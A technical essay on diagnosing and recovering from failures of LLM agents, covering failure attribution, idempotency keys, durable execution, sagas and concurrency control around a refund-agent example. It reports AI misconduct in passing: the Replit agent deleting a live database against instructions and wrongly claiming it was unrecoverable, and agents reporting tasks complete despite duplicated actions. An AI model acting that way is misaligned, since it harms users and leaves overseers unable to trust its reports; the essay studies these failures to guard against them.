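Cemri and colleagues' *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (2025) is the best-known attempt to classify what goes wrong when several agents work together. They derived 14 types of failure from 150 recorded runs, and according to *The Ineliminable Anchor* (2026) the full collection has 1,642 runs from seven agent frameworks. *Superficial Success vs. Internal Breakdown* (2026) summarises the three groups:

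- System design issues include breaking the task's requirements, stepping outside an assigned role, and having no rule for when to stop.
- Inter-agent misalignment includes ignoring another agent's input, drifting away from the task, and restarting a conversation.
- Task verification failures include skipping a check of the result or doing the check badly.

The groups suggest whether to look for a fix in the instructions, the handoffs or the final check. They don't cover everything. *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (2026) points out that some failure types, such as a reset conversation, apply only when the agents share one process, not when each keeps private state.

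A label also doesn't establish a cause. *Think Locally, Explain Globally* (2026) applied the taxonomy to its own agents' runs and found that incorrect verification best distinguished failed runs from successful ones. With one model, it occurred in 94% of failed runs but also in 50% of successful ones, so an engineer who finds incorrect verification in a failed run can't be sure that it caused the failure.

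### How well people find the responsible step

Failure attribution means finding which agent and which step caused a failure. *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang et al., 2025) defines the decisive error as the earliest mistake that, if corrected, would have made the run succeed. Its dataset, Who&When, contains 184 failed runs labelled by experts.

Experts often disagree about which steps were at fault. In *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems*, Kim and colleagues (2026) asked three experts to mark every step that contributed to the failure in each of 289 runs. All three agreed on only 16.2% of the steps that anyone marked, and 56.1% were marked by only one expert. Many disagreements arose because the experts had different ideas of what the agents should have done, such as whether to search the web or write code first. Each expert spent an average of 14 minutes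 per run on the shorter type of run and 31 minutes on the longer type.

*AgentRx* (Barke, Goyal and colleagues, 2026) reported much better agreement. Its three annotators scored 0.89 for agreement on 30 runs, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. They had shared guidelines, a fixed list of nine causes and the narrower task of finding the first failure that the run never recovered from. The shop could probably make its diagnoses more consistent in the same way, by first writing down what a correct refund run looks like.

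Agreement is also high on the simpler question of whether the agent or the task was at fault. In *Verifying the Verifiers*, people scored 0.929 on this question for programming tasks, and a model that could run the code and its tests came fairly close at 0.833.

### How well software finds it

The best method that Zhang and colleagues tested in 2025 identified the agent responsible for the failure in 53.5% of runs and the exact step in 14.2%. Newer methods do considerably better, mostly by giving the model more useful input than the raw record of the run.

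AgentRx, a tool built by Barke and colleagues, has a model write checks based on the tool descriptions, the company's policy and the run so far. In one retail run, the agent told the customer that 11 T-shirt options were available, and AgentRx generated a check that recounted them from the tool's reply. AgentRx tests every step this way, lists the violations with their evidence, and gives the list to a model that picks the critical step. On 39 failed retail runs, with tasks such as returns and exchanges, it found the exact critical step 42.7% of the time, compared with 18.8% for an adapted version of the earlier Who&When method. AgentRx cost about 18 cents a run in the cheaper of its two modes.

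The list of violations can also mislead. In one run, a coordinating agent wrongly assumed it had downloaded a PDF and planned the rest of the work around it. AgentRx instead attributed the failure to a safety filter that blocked the agent much later, at step 51.

*DeFA* (Deng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) tries to recover the missing links between steps in a trace. A model identifies which steps used the results of earlier ones, marks suspicious steps, and follows their effects forwards and backwards. In one example, an agent retrieved a table of films at step 12, a second agent left out a film when comparing two rankings at step 16, and the wrong count appeared at step 19. DeFA correctly identified step 16 as the source of the error. The recovered links appear to matter a great deal, since removing them from the final judgement lowered accuracy from 52.7% to 40.2%.

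*RecordRoute* (Duan, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses a small ranking program instead of a language model to look for the faulty step in a run. The program learns from labelled failures which words and fragments of text distinguish that step from the others in the same run. It takes about 9 milliseconds per run on an ordinary processor.

The table gives the share of runs in which each method found the exact step:

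| Study | Failed runs | Origin of the failures | Accuracy | Best baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Barke and colleagues | 39 retail runs | Natural | 42.7% | 31.6% |
| Deng and colleagues | 184, Who&When | Natural | 52.7% | 43.5% |
| Duan and colleagues | 218, TraceElephant | Natural | 27.1% | 23.9% |
| Duan and colleagues | 126, part of Who&When | Natural | 37.5% | 34.9% |
| Deng and colleagues | 300, Who&When Pro | Injected | 80.3% | 72.0% |
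| Duan and colleagues | 6,257, Who&When Pro | Injected | 88.5% | 77.1% |

The results are far better on injected errors. *Who&When Pro* replays the start of a successful run, inserts an error and lets the run continue. This gives thousands of failures with a known origin, but the inserted errors are often easy to recognise.

In *Auditing Failure Attribution*, Xu and Gao (2026) trained a simple word-based classifier that reads the agent's reasoning one step at a time, so it can't compare a claim with earlier evidence. It still found 95% of the injected errors in one agent system and all of them in another. GPT-4.1, which read whole runs, found 58.8% of the errors in the second system. In that system, the agent's written reasoning also stopped right after the injected error. Models trained on the benchmark's labels learned this shortcut and scored nearly 100%, but their scores fell by 31 to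 99 percentage points when Xu and Gao added reasoning to the later steps.

On a different benchmark, a similar classifier scored 65.7% on injected errors, compared with 48.1% for GPT-4.1, but only 20.0% on natural ones, compared with 54.5% for GPT-4.1. Results on natural failures are therefore the better guide for the shop. Duan and colleagues' program also depends on having seen the agent framework in training. On frameworks it hadn't seen, it found 49.0% of the injected errors, while always choosing the last step found 49.4%.

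According to In and colleagues, earlier studies made models look worse than they are by accepting only one answer where experts would give several. That is probably part of the explanation, but when only one expert in three marks a step, that expert may be mistaken. Deng and colleagues' method still missed the labelled step by more than three steps in 28% of the Who&When runs. Long runs are also a serious problem. The method found the exact step in 45.8% of runs with 11 to 32 steps, but only 17.2% of longer ones. None of these tests used the strongest current models, which may do better.

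At this level of accuracy, the methods are most useful for shortlisting steps to check. Duan and colleagues' program included the labelled step in its first three suggestions for 77.8% of the 126 natural failures. An engineer could check three steps in a few minutes and then test the most likely one by running the agent again.

### Replaying a run

If the harness saved every model output and tool result, an engineer can play the run back. The harness uses the saved outputs instead of calling the model, and the saved results instead of calling the payment service, so it repeats the run exactly without issuing a second refund. (Engineers also use this technique to resume interrupted work.) Playback helps find faults in the harness, such as code that cuts the last digit off an order number. It can't show why the model requested a particular refund, because the model isn't called during playback.

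To test a possible cause, the engineer has to change something, and the recording no longer applies from that point on. Suppose the agent read an outdated policy page at step 5 and the engineer removes that page. The model has to generate a new step 6, which may include a lookup that the first run never made. The engineer therefore needs a sandbox with a copy of the shop's data as it was at step 5. The engineer also has to repeat the new run because the agent's output varies.

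*Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual* argues that anyone who blames a failure on something in an agent's history should run this kind of test, after first measuring how faithfully they can restore the original state. In its experiment, the researchers saved 24 states of a simulated environment in which tools failed at random, restored them, and continued with a fixed program instead of a model. The restored data was identical to the original, but the continuation differed from the original run in 9 of the 24 states when tools failed 5% of the time, and in 20 when they failed 20% of the time. The saved copy had left out the current position in the random number sequence, and restoring it removed all the differences.

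The restored copies agreed with one another in all 24 states, so an engineer has to compare them with the original run to find the differences. These differences never changed the final outcome in this experiment, so their effect on a real agent is unknown.

For the outdated policy page, the engineer could restore the state just before the agent reads it and run the agent 50 times with the page and 50 times with a harmless page of the same length. Using a substitute keeps the amount of text the same, so a difference is more likely to come from what the page says. Suppose the results are:

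| Page | Runs | Bad refunds | Failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outdated policy | 50 | 18 | 36% |
| Harmless substitute | 50 | 6 | 12% |

The difference is 24 percentage points. Its standard error is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.36 \times 0.64}{50} + \frac{0.12 \times 0.88}{50}} \approx 0.082$$

and the 95% confidence interval is about 1.96 times that on either side, or roughly 8 to 40 points. The page very probably contributes to the bad refunds, although the size of its effect is uncertain. With only 10 runs of each kind and the same rates, the interval would run from about −12 to 60 points, and the engineer couldn't rule out chance.

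One run of each kind would be nearly useless. If the true failure rates are 36% with the outdated policy and 12% with the harmless page, both runs would have the same outcome 61% of the time, which would suggest that the page makes no difference. In another 8% of cases, only the run with the harmless page would fail, and the engineer might conclude that the outdated policy prevents bad refunds.

If the agent has already acted on the page, for example by changing the order's status, removing the page from the text leaves the wrong status in the database. The engineer would then be testing the agent in a situation that could never have arisen without the page. Starting the test before the agent reads the page avoids this.

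At nine seconds each, the 100 runs take 15 minutes one after another. Six refunds were still bad with the harmless page, so something else can also cause the failure. The shop should delete the outdated policy and then test the next suspected cause on the shortlist.

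## Retries, recovery and undoing actions

An engineer can replay a recorded run as often as needed because playback never contacts the payment service. Repeating a live request is riskier, since the first attempt may have moved money even if the agent received an error. Engineers have good remedies for this risk, although some actions cannot be undone by any program. Agents can use most of these remedies if the harness, rather than the model, tracks what the agent has attempted.

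### A refund with a lost reply

Suppose the refund agent asks the payment service to refund $40 for the lamp. The harness waits ten seconds, receives nothing and reports a timeout. The network may have lost the request, in which case no refund was issued. The service may have issued the refund, but the network lost the reply. Or the request may still be in a queue, and the service will issue the refund in a minute.

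If an agent requests a $40 refund for a $40 order and gets no response, it may retry without checking whether the first refund went through. That is right only if the network lost the request. If the first refund did go through, the customer gets a second one, for a total of $80. The service's rule against refunds above the price of the order doesn't prevent this if the service checks each refund separately, because each one is within the limit.

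The standard remedy is an idempotency key, a unique identifier that makes a repeated request harmless:

1. Before the first attempt, the harness creates a random key, such as 7f3a, saves it and sends it with the request.
2. The payment service finds no record of 7f3a, so it issues the refund and stores the key with the result.
3. The network loses the reply, and the harness sends the same request again with the same key.
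4. The service finds 7f3a in its records and returns the stored result without paying again.

If the first request is merely late, the service pays on whichever copy arrives first and ignores the other. The table compares this with a blind retry and with looking up the refund before retrying:

| What happened to the first request | Blind retry | Look up, then retry if absent | Retry with the same key |
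|---|---|---|---|
| The network lost it | $40 | $40 | $40 |
| The service paid, but the reply got lost | $80 | $40 | $40 |
| It arrives after the lookup | $80 | $80 | $40 |

The key prevents a duplicate payment only while the service stores it. *Agent-First Tool API* (2026), a design for company tools, sets a default of 24 hours. If a run stalls on Friday and resumes on Monday, retrying would repeat the payment.

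### Keys when a model writes the request

Programmers sometimes compute the key from the request, for example by hashing its text. This works for a fixed program, which sends identical text each time. But if the harness reports the timeout to the model, the model writes a new request, and the reason field might change from "lamp arrived broken" to "refund for damaged lamp". The hash then changes even though the refund is the same, so the payment service pays twice.

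*Agent-First Tool API* derives the key from selected fields only. If those fields are the order number and the amount, rewording the reason doesn't change the key. But if the customer bought two $40 lamps in one order and both arrived broken on different days, the two refunds would share a key, and the service would withhold the second. No choice of fields solves this, because a retry and a new refund can contain exactly the same text.

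The harness should therefore assign the key to the intended operation, such as "refund the lamp reported on this ticket", before the first attempt. If the model asks for the refund again while the outcome is unknown, the harness resends the saved request with its original key and ignores the new wording, because some payment services, including Stripe, reject a reused key if the rest of the request has changed. The harness creates a new operation for a separate refund only after the outcome of the first is confirmed.

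Li (2026), in *Where Does Exactly-Once Live?*, tested nine models in 25,930 runs on simulated services for billing, email, tickets and similar work. When Li changed the services so that every non-repeatable write accepted a key, agents attached one in 98% of the runs with a fault. The share of runs with a duplicated action fell from 28% to 4%.

Li also looked at retries made while the original request was still on its way. None of the 432 retries that reused the original key caused a duplicate, but 68% of the 56 retries whose first attempt had no key did. The agent changed the key in only two cases, for example by adding "-retry1", and both caused duplicates. Leaving out the key at the start therefore seems much more common than changing it later. A harness that assigns the keys prevents both mistakes. These agents supplied their own keys, so the study doesn't show how often rewording a request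 would change a key computed from its text.

### An experiment with verified tool calls

Many services don't accept idempotency keys. An agent can instead check whether the action took effect and retry only if it didn't. *Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures* (Kalappurackal Mansoor, Phadke and Rana, 2026) tests a wrapper around tool calls that does this and also attaches a key.

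The experiments used one small model, Google's Gemini Flash-Lite, and two simulated tasks. In the customer task, the agent had to create a customer record, set its status to active and send one welcome message. In the invoice task, it had to update an invoice row, create a matching record and mark it as recorded. The simulator injected four kinds of fault: timeouts after the request had gone out, updates that took time to become visible, partly completed actions, and conflicts with other changes. At the high setting, the probability was 35% for a timeout and 25% for a delayed update.

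The baseline agent was instructed to retry failed calls without checking their outcomes or using keys. The wrapper checked the outcome of an uncertain call and allowed at most one retry. Each combination of task, fault level and method had 25 runs, for a total of 300.

| Task and fault level | Success, baseline | Success, wrapper | Duplicates, baseline | Duplicates, wrapper |
|---|---|---|---|---|
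| Customer, low | 92% | 100% | 20% | 0% |
| Customer, medium | 84% | 100% | 44% | 16% |
| Customer, high | 64% | 100% | 72% | 20% |
| Invoice, low | 100% | 100% | 32% | 0% |
| Invoice, medium | 96% | 96% | 52% | 16% |
| Invoice, high | 96% | 100% | 76% | 20% |

A run can count as both a success and a duplicate. The published success condition for activating a customer checks the status and the activation time, but not the number of messages. In the invoice results, the baseline nearly always finished with the right record but usually wrote something twice in the process, so a company should count actions as well as final states.

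In a separate test on the customer task at the medium fault level, Kalappurackal Mansoor and colleagues compared three methods. Retrying without checking succeeded in about 58% of runs and caused duplicates in 42%. Checking and then retrying if necessary succeeded in 72% and caused duplicates in 28%. Checking without ever retrying succeeded in 80% and caused duplicates in 20%. The gap between the two checking methods is small and may be due to chance, but it is plausible because each retry is another opportunity for a fault.

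The experiment is good evidence that blind retries are harmful, but weaker evidence about how much the wrapper would help in practice. The baseline was told to retry without checking, and a current model would often check if it weren't given that instruction. The main comparison also didn't separate the effect of the keys from that of the checks, which the researchers wrote by hand for two tasks in a simulator. The paper describes the reduction in duplicates as significant in every setting, but two of the six reductions, both on the customer task, narrowly miss the usual threshold for statistical significance.

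### When looking first is not enough

In Li's tests, when the service had acted but its reply got lost, six leading models duplicated the action in only 0.5% of runs, because they checked whether it had happened before retrying. When the original request was still on its way, the same models duplicated the action in 56% of runs. They checked, found nothing and sent the request again, and then the original arrived.

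No amount of care in checking can remove this problem. Suppose an agent always finishes the task within time $T$ when the network has lost the request. To do that, it must send the request again by time $T$. Now suppose the original request is only delayed, by a time $\delta$, and that completed actions take a time $\lambda$ to appear in lookups. If

$$\delta > T + \lambda$$

every lookup gives the same answer as it would for a lost request. The agent therefore resends it, and the service performs both copies. Waiting solves this only if the service guarantees a maximum delay. In tests with delays of up to two hours, a harness that waited an hour before checking still failed to get exactly one action in 16% of runs, and an average run took 50 minutes. With keys that the harness attached, the failure rate was 6% and a run took 1.5 minutes.

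Giving agents a way to look up an action's result can increase duplicates. Agents duplicated 28% to 31% of non-repeatable actions when they had a lookup, but only 13% when they didn't, because without one they usually asked a person. Telling the model about a safeguard had a similar effect. When GPT-6 Sol was told that Li's harness would check before any identical retry, it asked for help less often, and its duplicate rate on delayed requests rose from 50% to 71%.

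The shop should also turn off automatic retries in the software libraries that its harness uses, unless the request includes a key. These retries happen before the model sees any error. In Li's tests, they reduced the share of runs that performed each required action exactly once from 72% to 50%. The shop also cannot rely on the agent's report, because agents described the task as completed in 90% of the runs in which they had duplicated something.

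### Resuming after a crash

The harness keeps running after a timeout, but if it crashes halfway through a ticket, it also loses its record of the work in progress. Durable execution deals with this by saving the result of every completed step. After a crash, the software replays the run from the saved results and then continues with live calls. Some systems save a checkpoint, a copy of the program's whole state, and continue from there.

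Durable execution assumes that the program takes the same path the second time, and calling the model again breaks that assumption. Suppose the agent refunds $40 and the harness crashes before closing the ticket. On a second reading, the model may decide to give the customer $40 of store credit. The credit is a different action with a different key, so nothing stops it, and the customer gets both. The harness has to treat the model's output as a saved result like any other. For each round it should record:

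- the model's full output, before acting on it
- the intended action, with its arguments and key, before sending it
- the reply from the service
- any approval, and anything else that could differ on a second run, such as the current time

A harness can still crash after it acts but before it records the result. *Agent libOS* (2026), a design for software that runs agents, distinguishes three situations that the harness may find when it restarts. If the log contains no intended refund, the harness never sent one. If the log contains an intended refund and proof that sending had not begun, the harness can safely drop the refund. If sending may have begun, the outcome is unknown, and neither a timeout nor the crash is evidence that the refund didn't happen. The harness must then find out from the payment service whether it did.

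In *Idempotency Is Not Recovery*, Xu (2026) replayed 96 recorded model responses through several versions of a harness while injecting crashes, lost replies and storage errors, for 7,513 trials on each of two computers. In 200 trials with crashes or repeated requests, the full version never repeated an action, while three simpler versions each repeated an action 117 times.

Xu then switched off only the step that queries the outside system about what happened. The keys still prevented every duplicate. But in all 100 trials with a crash after the action, the harness couldn't determine whether the action had happened, so an agent in that position can't truthfully tell the customer whether the money is coming.

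The full version handled about one-seventh as many operations per second as the simplest, but its 42 per second on the Linux machine is plenty for one agent. It marked an action as finished only when it had a saved record, so 75 of 100 storage faults left actions unresolved. All the trials came from 24 invented cases and one person's software, so the totals overstate the amount of independent evidence.

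### A contract for checkpoints

Developers usually get checkpoints from an agent framework, and frameworks differ in what they repeat after a restart. Khan (2026), in *Resume Means Resume*, proposes a contract of six rules that any framework should keep:

1. A resumed run continues from the last recorded state.
2. Each outside action happens at most once, however often the run stops and resumes.
3. If someone deliberately goes back to a decision and answers it differently, the new branch follows the new answer.
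4. The framework rejects invalid state instead of saving it.
5. One approval counts only once.
6. Identical records lead to identical recovery decisions.

Khan used a model checker, a program that explores every state a design can reach, to confirm that a reference design keeps all six rules. Khan then tested specific versions of five frameworks, with fixed code in place of a language model. No two behaved alike:

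| Framework | Result |
|---|---|
| LangGraph 1.2.9 | Repeated completed work after a crash, but not after a pause for approval |
| CrewAI 1.15.2 | Repeated completed work, although its documentation says that it doesn't |
| LlamaIndex Workflows 2.22.2 | Repeated earlier work in an unfinished step, as its documentation warns |
| pydantic-graph 1.107.1 | Could not resume after a crash in the middle of a step |
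| AutoGen AgentChat 0.7.5 | Rejected altered state with an error, the only one of the five to do so |

After a crash, LangGraph reran completed work even though it had saved the result. A refund agent built on it would pay twice in that situation, unless the payment service recognised the repeated request by its idempotency key. The harness has to save that key outside the step that the framework repeats, so that the same key is available after the restart. If the step generates a new random key each time it runs, the payment service can't match the retry to the original refund.

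Khan also found problems with approvals. When several processes resumed the same paused run at once, nearly all of them carried out the approved action. In another test, Khan returned to an approval that had already been answered and gave the opposite answer, but LangGraph reused the old one.

A repeated answer to an approval request may be an accidental copy, which should do nothing, or a deliberate request for a new branch, which should act. Khan proves that if the messages are identical, no framework can handle both cases correctly without extra information. The same reasoning applies when a model sends a request for a $40 refund twice, which is a good argument for labelling each intended operation.

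Khan doesn't estimate how often these failures occur in practice, and newer versions may behave differently. A sensible test for a company choosing a framework is to kill a run just after a simulated refund, resume it and count the refunds.

### Sagas and compensating actions

Sometimes a task fails partway through even though the harness has an accurate record of what happened. Suppose the customer wants a better lamp instead of a refund. The agent reserves the new lamp, books a courier and tries to charge the $8 price difference, but the card company refuses the charge. If all three steps were changes to one database, a single transaction could cancel them together, but no such transaction exists across a warehouse, a courier firm and a card company.

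Hector Garcia-Molina and Kenneth Salem proposed the saga for this kind of work in 1987. Each step $T_i$ has a compensating action $C_i$ that offsets it. If step $j$ fails, the program performs the compensating actions for the earlier steps in reverse order:

$$T_1, T_2, \dots, T_{j-1}, C_{j-1}, \dots, C_2, C_1$$

For the lamp, the harness cancels the courier and then releases the reservation. These compensating actions need their own keys and retries because they can also time out. Other agents may have acted on the reserved stock in the meantime.

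In an ordinary saga, engineers define the steps and their compensating actions in advance. An agent chooses its steps as it goes, so the harness has to save a compensating action each time a step succeeds, along with details such as a courier's booking number. Engineers can still write the compensating action for each tool beforehand. Leaving the model to invent one after a failure would add another chance of error during recovery.

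Compensation also doesn't restore the past. The courier may charge a cancellation fee, and a second email can correct the first but can't unsend it. The harness therefore needs to treat actions differently according to what can be done about them afterwards:

| Class | Example | What the harness should do |
|---|---|---|
| Reversible | Changing a ticket's status | Save the old value, then act |
| Compensable | Booking a courier | Save the compensating action and its cost, then act |
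| Irreversible | Sending an email | Wait until everything else has succeeded, then act |

Whether an action is compensable can depend on the circumstances. A courier booking is compensable only until the van leaves. The shop can't simply take a refund back from the customer's card, so the harness should treat refunds as irreversible, even though they look compensable, and leave them until late in the run.

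### Tests of three systems

*SagaLLM* (Chang and Geng, 2025) applies sagas to groups of agents. Its main example is a trip with flights, hotels and trains, in which a failed booking triggers the cancellation of earlier ones. Separate agents check each step, and a log outside the models records what has already happened.

The tests, however, involved four scheduling puzzles and no real bookings. In one, friends had to reach a wedding after an accident slowed the traffic at 1:00. DeepSeek R1's revised schedule had a driver setting off for the airport at 1:05, although he had already arrived there at 12:40. The example supports keeping the history outside the model but provides little evidence about compensation. Chang and Geng give no success rates, and they ran the tests in March 2025 on models that are now old. They also write that only SagaLLM handled the accident correctly, yet they describe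 OpenAI o1's schedule as feasible.

*Atomix* (Mohammadi, Potamitis and colleagues, 2026) tested actual messages and changes to data. The system sits between the agent and its tools, and a developer assigns each tool to a class. Reversible and compensable actions run immediately. If the agent asks to send an email, Atomix holds the email and replies that it is queued. It sends the email once the group of actions is complete and no earlier conflicting work is outstanding. If something fails first, it discards the email and compensates for the actions that have already run.

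To test this, Mohammadi and colleagues set up 500 workflows that failed in various ways, so that a message should never have gone out:

| Method | Messages wrongly sent, out of 500 |
|---|---|
| No protection | 500 |
| Saga compensation | 400 |
| Restoring a checkpoint and retrying | 200 |
| Atomix | 0 |
| Atomix, with the email tool in the wrong class | 300 |

Two older methods that hold messages back also scored zero, but they needed more code for each tool. When the workflow succeeded, every method delivered all 500 messages. The results strongly favour holding irreversible actions over compensating for them afterwards. However, holding actions makes it safety-critical to classify tools correctly, and a tool such as a command line has no single correct class because it can do almost anything.

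Atomix had less of an advantage in completing tasks despite faults. In simulated retail work with GPT-4.1, where each tool call had a 30% chance of a fault, it finished 17 of 30 tasks cleanly. Restoring a checkpoint and retrying finished 16, and the other methods finished at most two. Holding an action back doesn't work if the next step needs its result. For example, a customer can't answer an email that is still in the queue. If a group contains two irreversible actions, the first can still succeed and the second fail.

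*AgentRewind* (Zhuang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes software that lets an agent return to an earlier point in its run. The software saves the agent's working files and the text of its run before each model call. When the agent gets stuck, it picks an earlier point and writes a short note about what went wrong. The software then restores the files and text from that point and adds the note.

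On 82 long engineering tasks, GPT-5.4 completed 62.2% without rewinding and 87.8% with it. Restoring the text but not the files gave 43.9%, worse than not rewinding, probably because the text no longer matched the files. Without the note, the figure was 51.2%.

One task shows why restoring a file is better than repairing it. A program run with the wrong setting overwrote six deliberately broken test files with valid ones. An agent that continued from there made new broken files, but their contents didn't match the originals. With AgentRewind, the agent restored the originals, kept its earlier repairs and ran the program correctly.

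The tasks suited rewinding because an automatic checker showed the agent which requirement it had failed. On an existing benchmark, Terminal-Bench 2.0, the gain was smaller, from 78.7% to 83.1%. AgentRewind also restores only files in the agent's workspace. If the refund agent paid a customer and then rewound to an earlier point, the payment would not be reversed, but the text would no longer include it unless the agent had put it in the note. The list of outside actions therefore has to be kept in a log that rewinding doesn't change.

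Rollback of any kind is still rare. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of research on agents' memory and state, found it in 27 of 435 works and reports that undoing external actions, such as payments, is even rarer.

### A deleted production database

In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, founder of the software-business community SaaStr, was building an application with Replit's coding agent. By his account, he had told the agent to make no further changes, but it ran a command that wiped the live database, which held records on about 1,200 executives and almost as many companies. The agent then told him that it couldn't restore the data. Lemkin tried Replit's rollback feature anyway, and it worked. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion unacceptable and said the company would separate test databases from live ones.

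The agent's permissions allowed the deletion, but the extent of the damage depended on the backup. An idempotency key would not have helped, because the command did the harm on its first run. Idempotency keys have the same limitation in recovery generally. *Agent Recovery Gone Wrong* (2026) examined recorded runs in which agents resumed partly finished work. A third of the harmful recoveries involved deletions or wrong first-time writes, which a key covers only partially.

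Lemkin's experience is also a reason not to trust an agent's claim about whether data is recoverable. If he had believed the agent, he might have started rebuilding the database by hand and overwritten something the rollback needed. It is safer to stop the agent, leave the damaged system as it is and have a person try the restore on a separate copy.

The usual rules for backups apply unchanged to agents, and there is more reason to follow them. Backups should be in a separate account whose credentials the agent can't reach, and nobody should be able to delete them for a minimum period. Someone should also practise restoring them, because an untested backup may be incomplete.

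Restoring a database from a backup doesn't undo actions taken outside it since the backup was made. Suppose the shop backs up its order database every hour and an agent wipes it 50 minutes after the last backup. At 10,000 tickets a day, the restored database will lack the records of about 350 tickets. Those customers already have their refunds, but their tickets will look open again, and the agent will start working through them. If the harness kept its keys in the same database, it will create new ones, and the payment service will refund those customers a second time. The shop should keep the agent stopped until someone has compared the restored orders with the payment provider's list of refunds.

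## Several agents changing the same data

Comparing the restored orders with the payment provider's list protects the shop from refunding the same customer twice. But two agents can still pay two different customers, each correctly, and together spend more than the shop allows. Database engineers have had ways to handle this since the 1970s, but these work best when each piece of work finishes in milliseconds, and an agent can take minutes.

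### Two refunds and one budget

Suppose the shop allows $1,000 of refunds a day and has paid $940 by mid-afternoon. One copy of the refund agent is handling a refund for a $40 lamp, and another is handling one for a $40 clock. The day's total is stored in one database field, which each agent reads before it pays and updates afterwards.

| Step | Agent A | Agent B | Total on record | Actually paid |
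|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Reads $940 | | $940 | $940 |
| 2 | | Reads $940 | $940 | $940 |
| 3 | | Pays $40, writes $980 | $980 | $980 |
| 4 | Pays $40, writes $980 | | $980 | $1,020 |

After step 3, agent A is relying on a stale read, a value that was correct when it was read but has since changed. At step 4, agent A overwrites agent B's figure, an error engineers call a lost update. The shop has overspent by $20, but its total shows $20 still available.

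The shop could drop the running total and have the agents add up the day's refund records instead. Neither agent then overwrites anything, but the shop still overspends. Both agents arrive at $940, and each adds a new record for $40. If $s$ is the amount already spent, $L$ is the limit, and $a$ and $b$ are the two refunds, then

$$s + a \le L, \qquad s + b \le L, \qquad s + a + b > L$$

In write skew, two programs read the same data and write to different places, and together they break a rule that either would have kept alone. *A Critique of ANSI SQL Isolation Levels* (Berenson, Bernstein and colleagues, 1995) defines it for databases and also describes a schedule that may hold at most eight hours of jobs, where two programs both see seven hours and each add one. *Provably Auditable and Safe LLM Agents from Human-Authored Ontologies* (Sterling, 2026) gives a version with agents, where one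 agent spends $45,000 and another spends $60,000 from a budget of $100,000.

A better model wouldn't prevent any of this, because each agent reasons correctly from what it read. The problem also occurs in released software. *Verified Detection and Prevention of Concurrency Anomalies* (Khan, 2026) reproduces a silent lost update in ByteDance's agent application deer-flow, using the project's own test.

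### Locks, version checks and serializable transactions

A transaction is a group of reads and writes that a database treats as one unit. Transactions are serializable if they produce the same result as they would running one at a time in some order. Whichever refund goes first, the other agent should see $980 and stop. Neither order leads to $1,020, so the outcome in the table is not serializable.

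Agent A can lock the total before reading it, so that agent B has to wait until A has finished. If the total is a sum of refund records, the lock must cover every record with today's date, including records that don't exist yet. Locks can cause a deadlock. If both agents hold a read lock and each waits for the other to release its lock before writing, neither can continue, and the database has to cancel one agent's transaction.

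With a version check, agents don't wait for each other. Each item has a version number, and a write succeeds only if the number hasn't changed since the agent read the item. Agent B's write moves the total from version 7 to version 8, so agent A's write fails and A has to start again. The agent must record the refund before sending the money, since a failed check can't reverse a payment.

Checking the versions of written items doesn't prevent write skew, because adding two new records doesn't create a version conflict. Berenson and colleagues showed that snapshot isolation, a common database setting, allows write skew. A fully serializable setting prevents it by tracking what each transaction read as well as wrote. The shop can also prevent it by making every refund update a shared total.

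These methods work unchanged for agents when the rule is as simple as a budget, as long as the model runs outside the transaction. The payment service can add up the day's refunds, check the limit and reserve $40 in one serializable transaction that takes a few milliseconds. It then sends the money, and releases the reservation if the payment definitely fails. The agent's earlier check of the budget only helps it avoid requests that the service would refuse.

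Sterling proposes this arrangement for agents in general. The agents suggest changes, and one component that can see the whole state checks each change against every rule before accepting it. This guarantees compliance only with rules that someone has written down.

### What a long run costs

If the shop instead locked the budget for the agent's whole run, at nine seconds a run, 10,000 tickets would need 90,000 seconds of locked time. A day has only 86,400 seconds, so the shop could not finish the tickets in a day, however many agents it had. Locking the budget only for a 10-millisecond transaction would reduce the total locked time to 100 seconds.

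A version check at the end of the run wastes work instead. If every ticket ends in a refund and the refunds occur at random times, another agent will have changed the total during about 65% of nine-second runs. Each of those runs would have to start again, and the operator would pay for its model calls a second time.

Not every task allows the decision to be moved into a short transaction. A programming agent may read dozens of files, spend minutes working out a change, and write code that depends on all of them. The position paper *Position* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that reads a file of shared functions and starts writing code that calls one of them. Meanwhile, a second agent renames the function, so the first agent's code no longer works. Generating text takes seconds or minutes, while most tool calls take milliseconds, so there is plenty of time for such changes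 while an agent is writing.

In *CoAgent*, Lyu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested pairs of agents on ten pairs of office and cloud-repair tasks designed to make the agents conflict. Without coordination, only 13% of trials ended correctly. Locks fixed most of the errors, but were only 1.04 times as fast as running the agents one after the other and led to 0.81 deadlocks per trial. Aborting and retrying was 0.93 times as fast as running them in sequence and used 1.83 times as many tokens.

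Khan found lower overhead for version-based control. Snapshot isolation added about 8% to token use on one workload, while locking multiplied it by up to 1.6 with one model and 2.3 with another. The results probably differ because the overhead depends on how often agents conflict. In Khan's tests, agents acted on outdated data in 1%, 35% or 100% of sessions, depending on the workload. Khan designed the 1% and 100% workloads to produce very low and very high rates.

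Agents also do badly when they have to manage locks themselves. In Lin's *Scaling long-running autonomous coding*, from the programming-tool company Cursor, agents claimed tasks through a shared file with a lock. They held the lock too long, failed to release it, or wrote to the file without it. Twenty agents slowed to the output of two or three. A version check was more robust, but with nobody in charge, the agents chose small, safe changes and avoided difficult work.

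Cursor eventually separated planners, which hand out tasks, from workers, which each use their own copy of the code. According to Lin's *Towards self-driving codebases*, requiring every change to be fully correct still slowed the system badly, so Cursor accepted a small, steady rate of errors and recommends a final repair pass before release. A software project can tolerate errors that are fixed before release, but the shop can't run a repair pass on refunds it has already paid.

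Locks work better when other software enforces them. In Carlini's *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes*, from Anthropic, 16 agents claimed tasks by adding small files to Git, the version-control system that held their code. If two agents claimed the same task, Git rejected the second claim. This worked while there were many separate failing tests to fix. When the agents started compiling the Linux kernel, they all hit the same bug, fixed it and overwrote one another's changes, so running 16 agents didn't help. Carlini solved this by having an existing compiler handle most of the kernel's files, so each agent could look for bugs in a different part.

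### Amdahl's law and teams of agents

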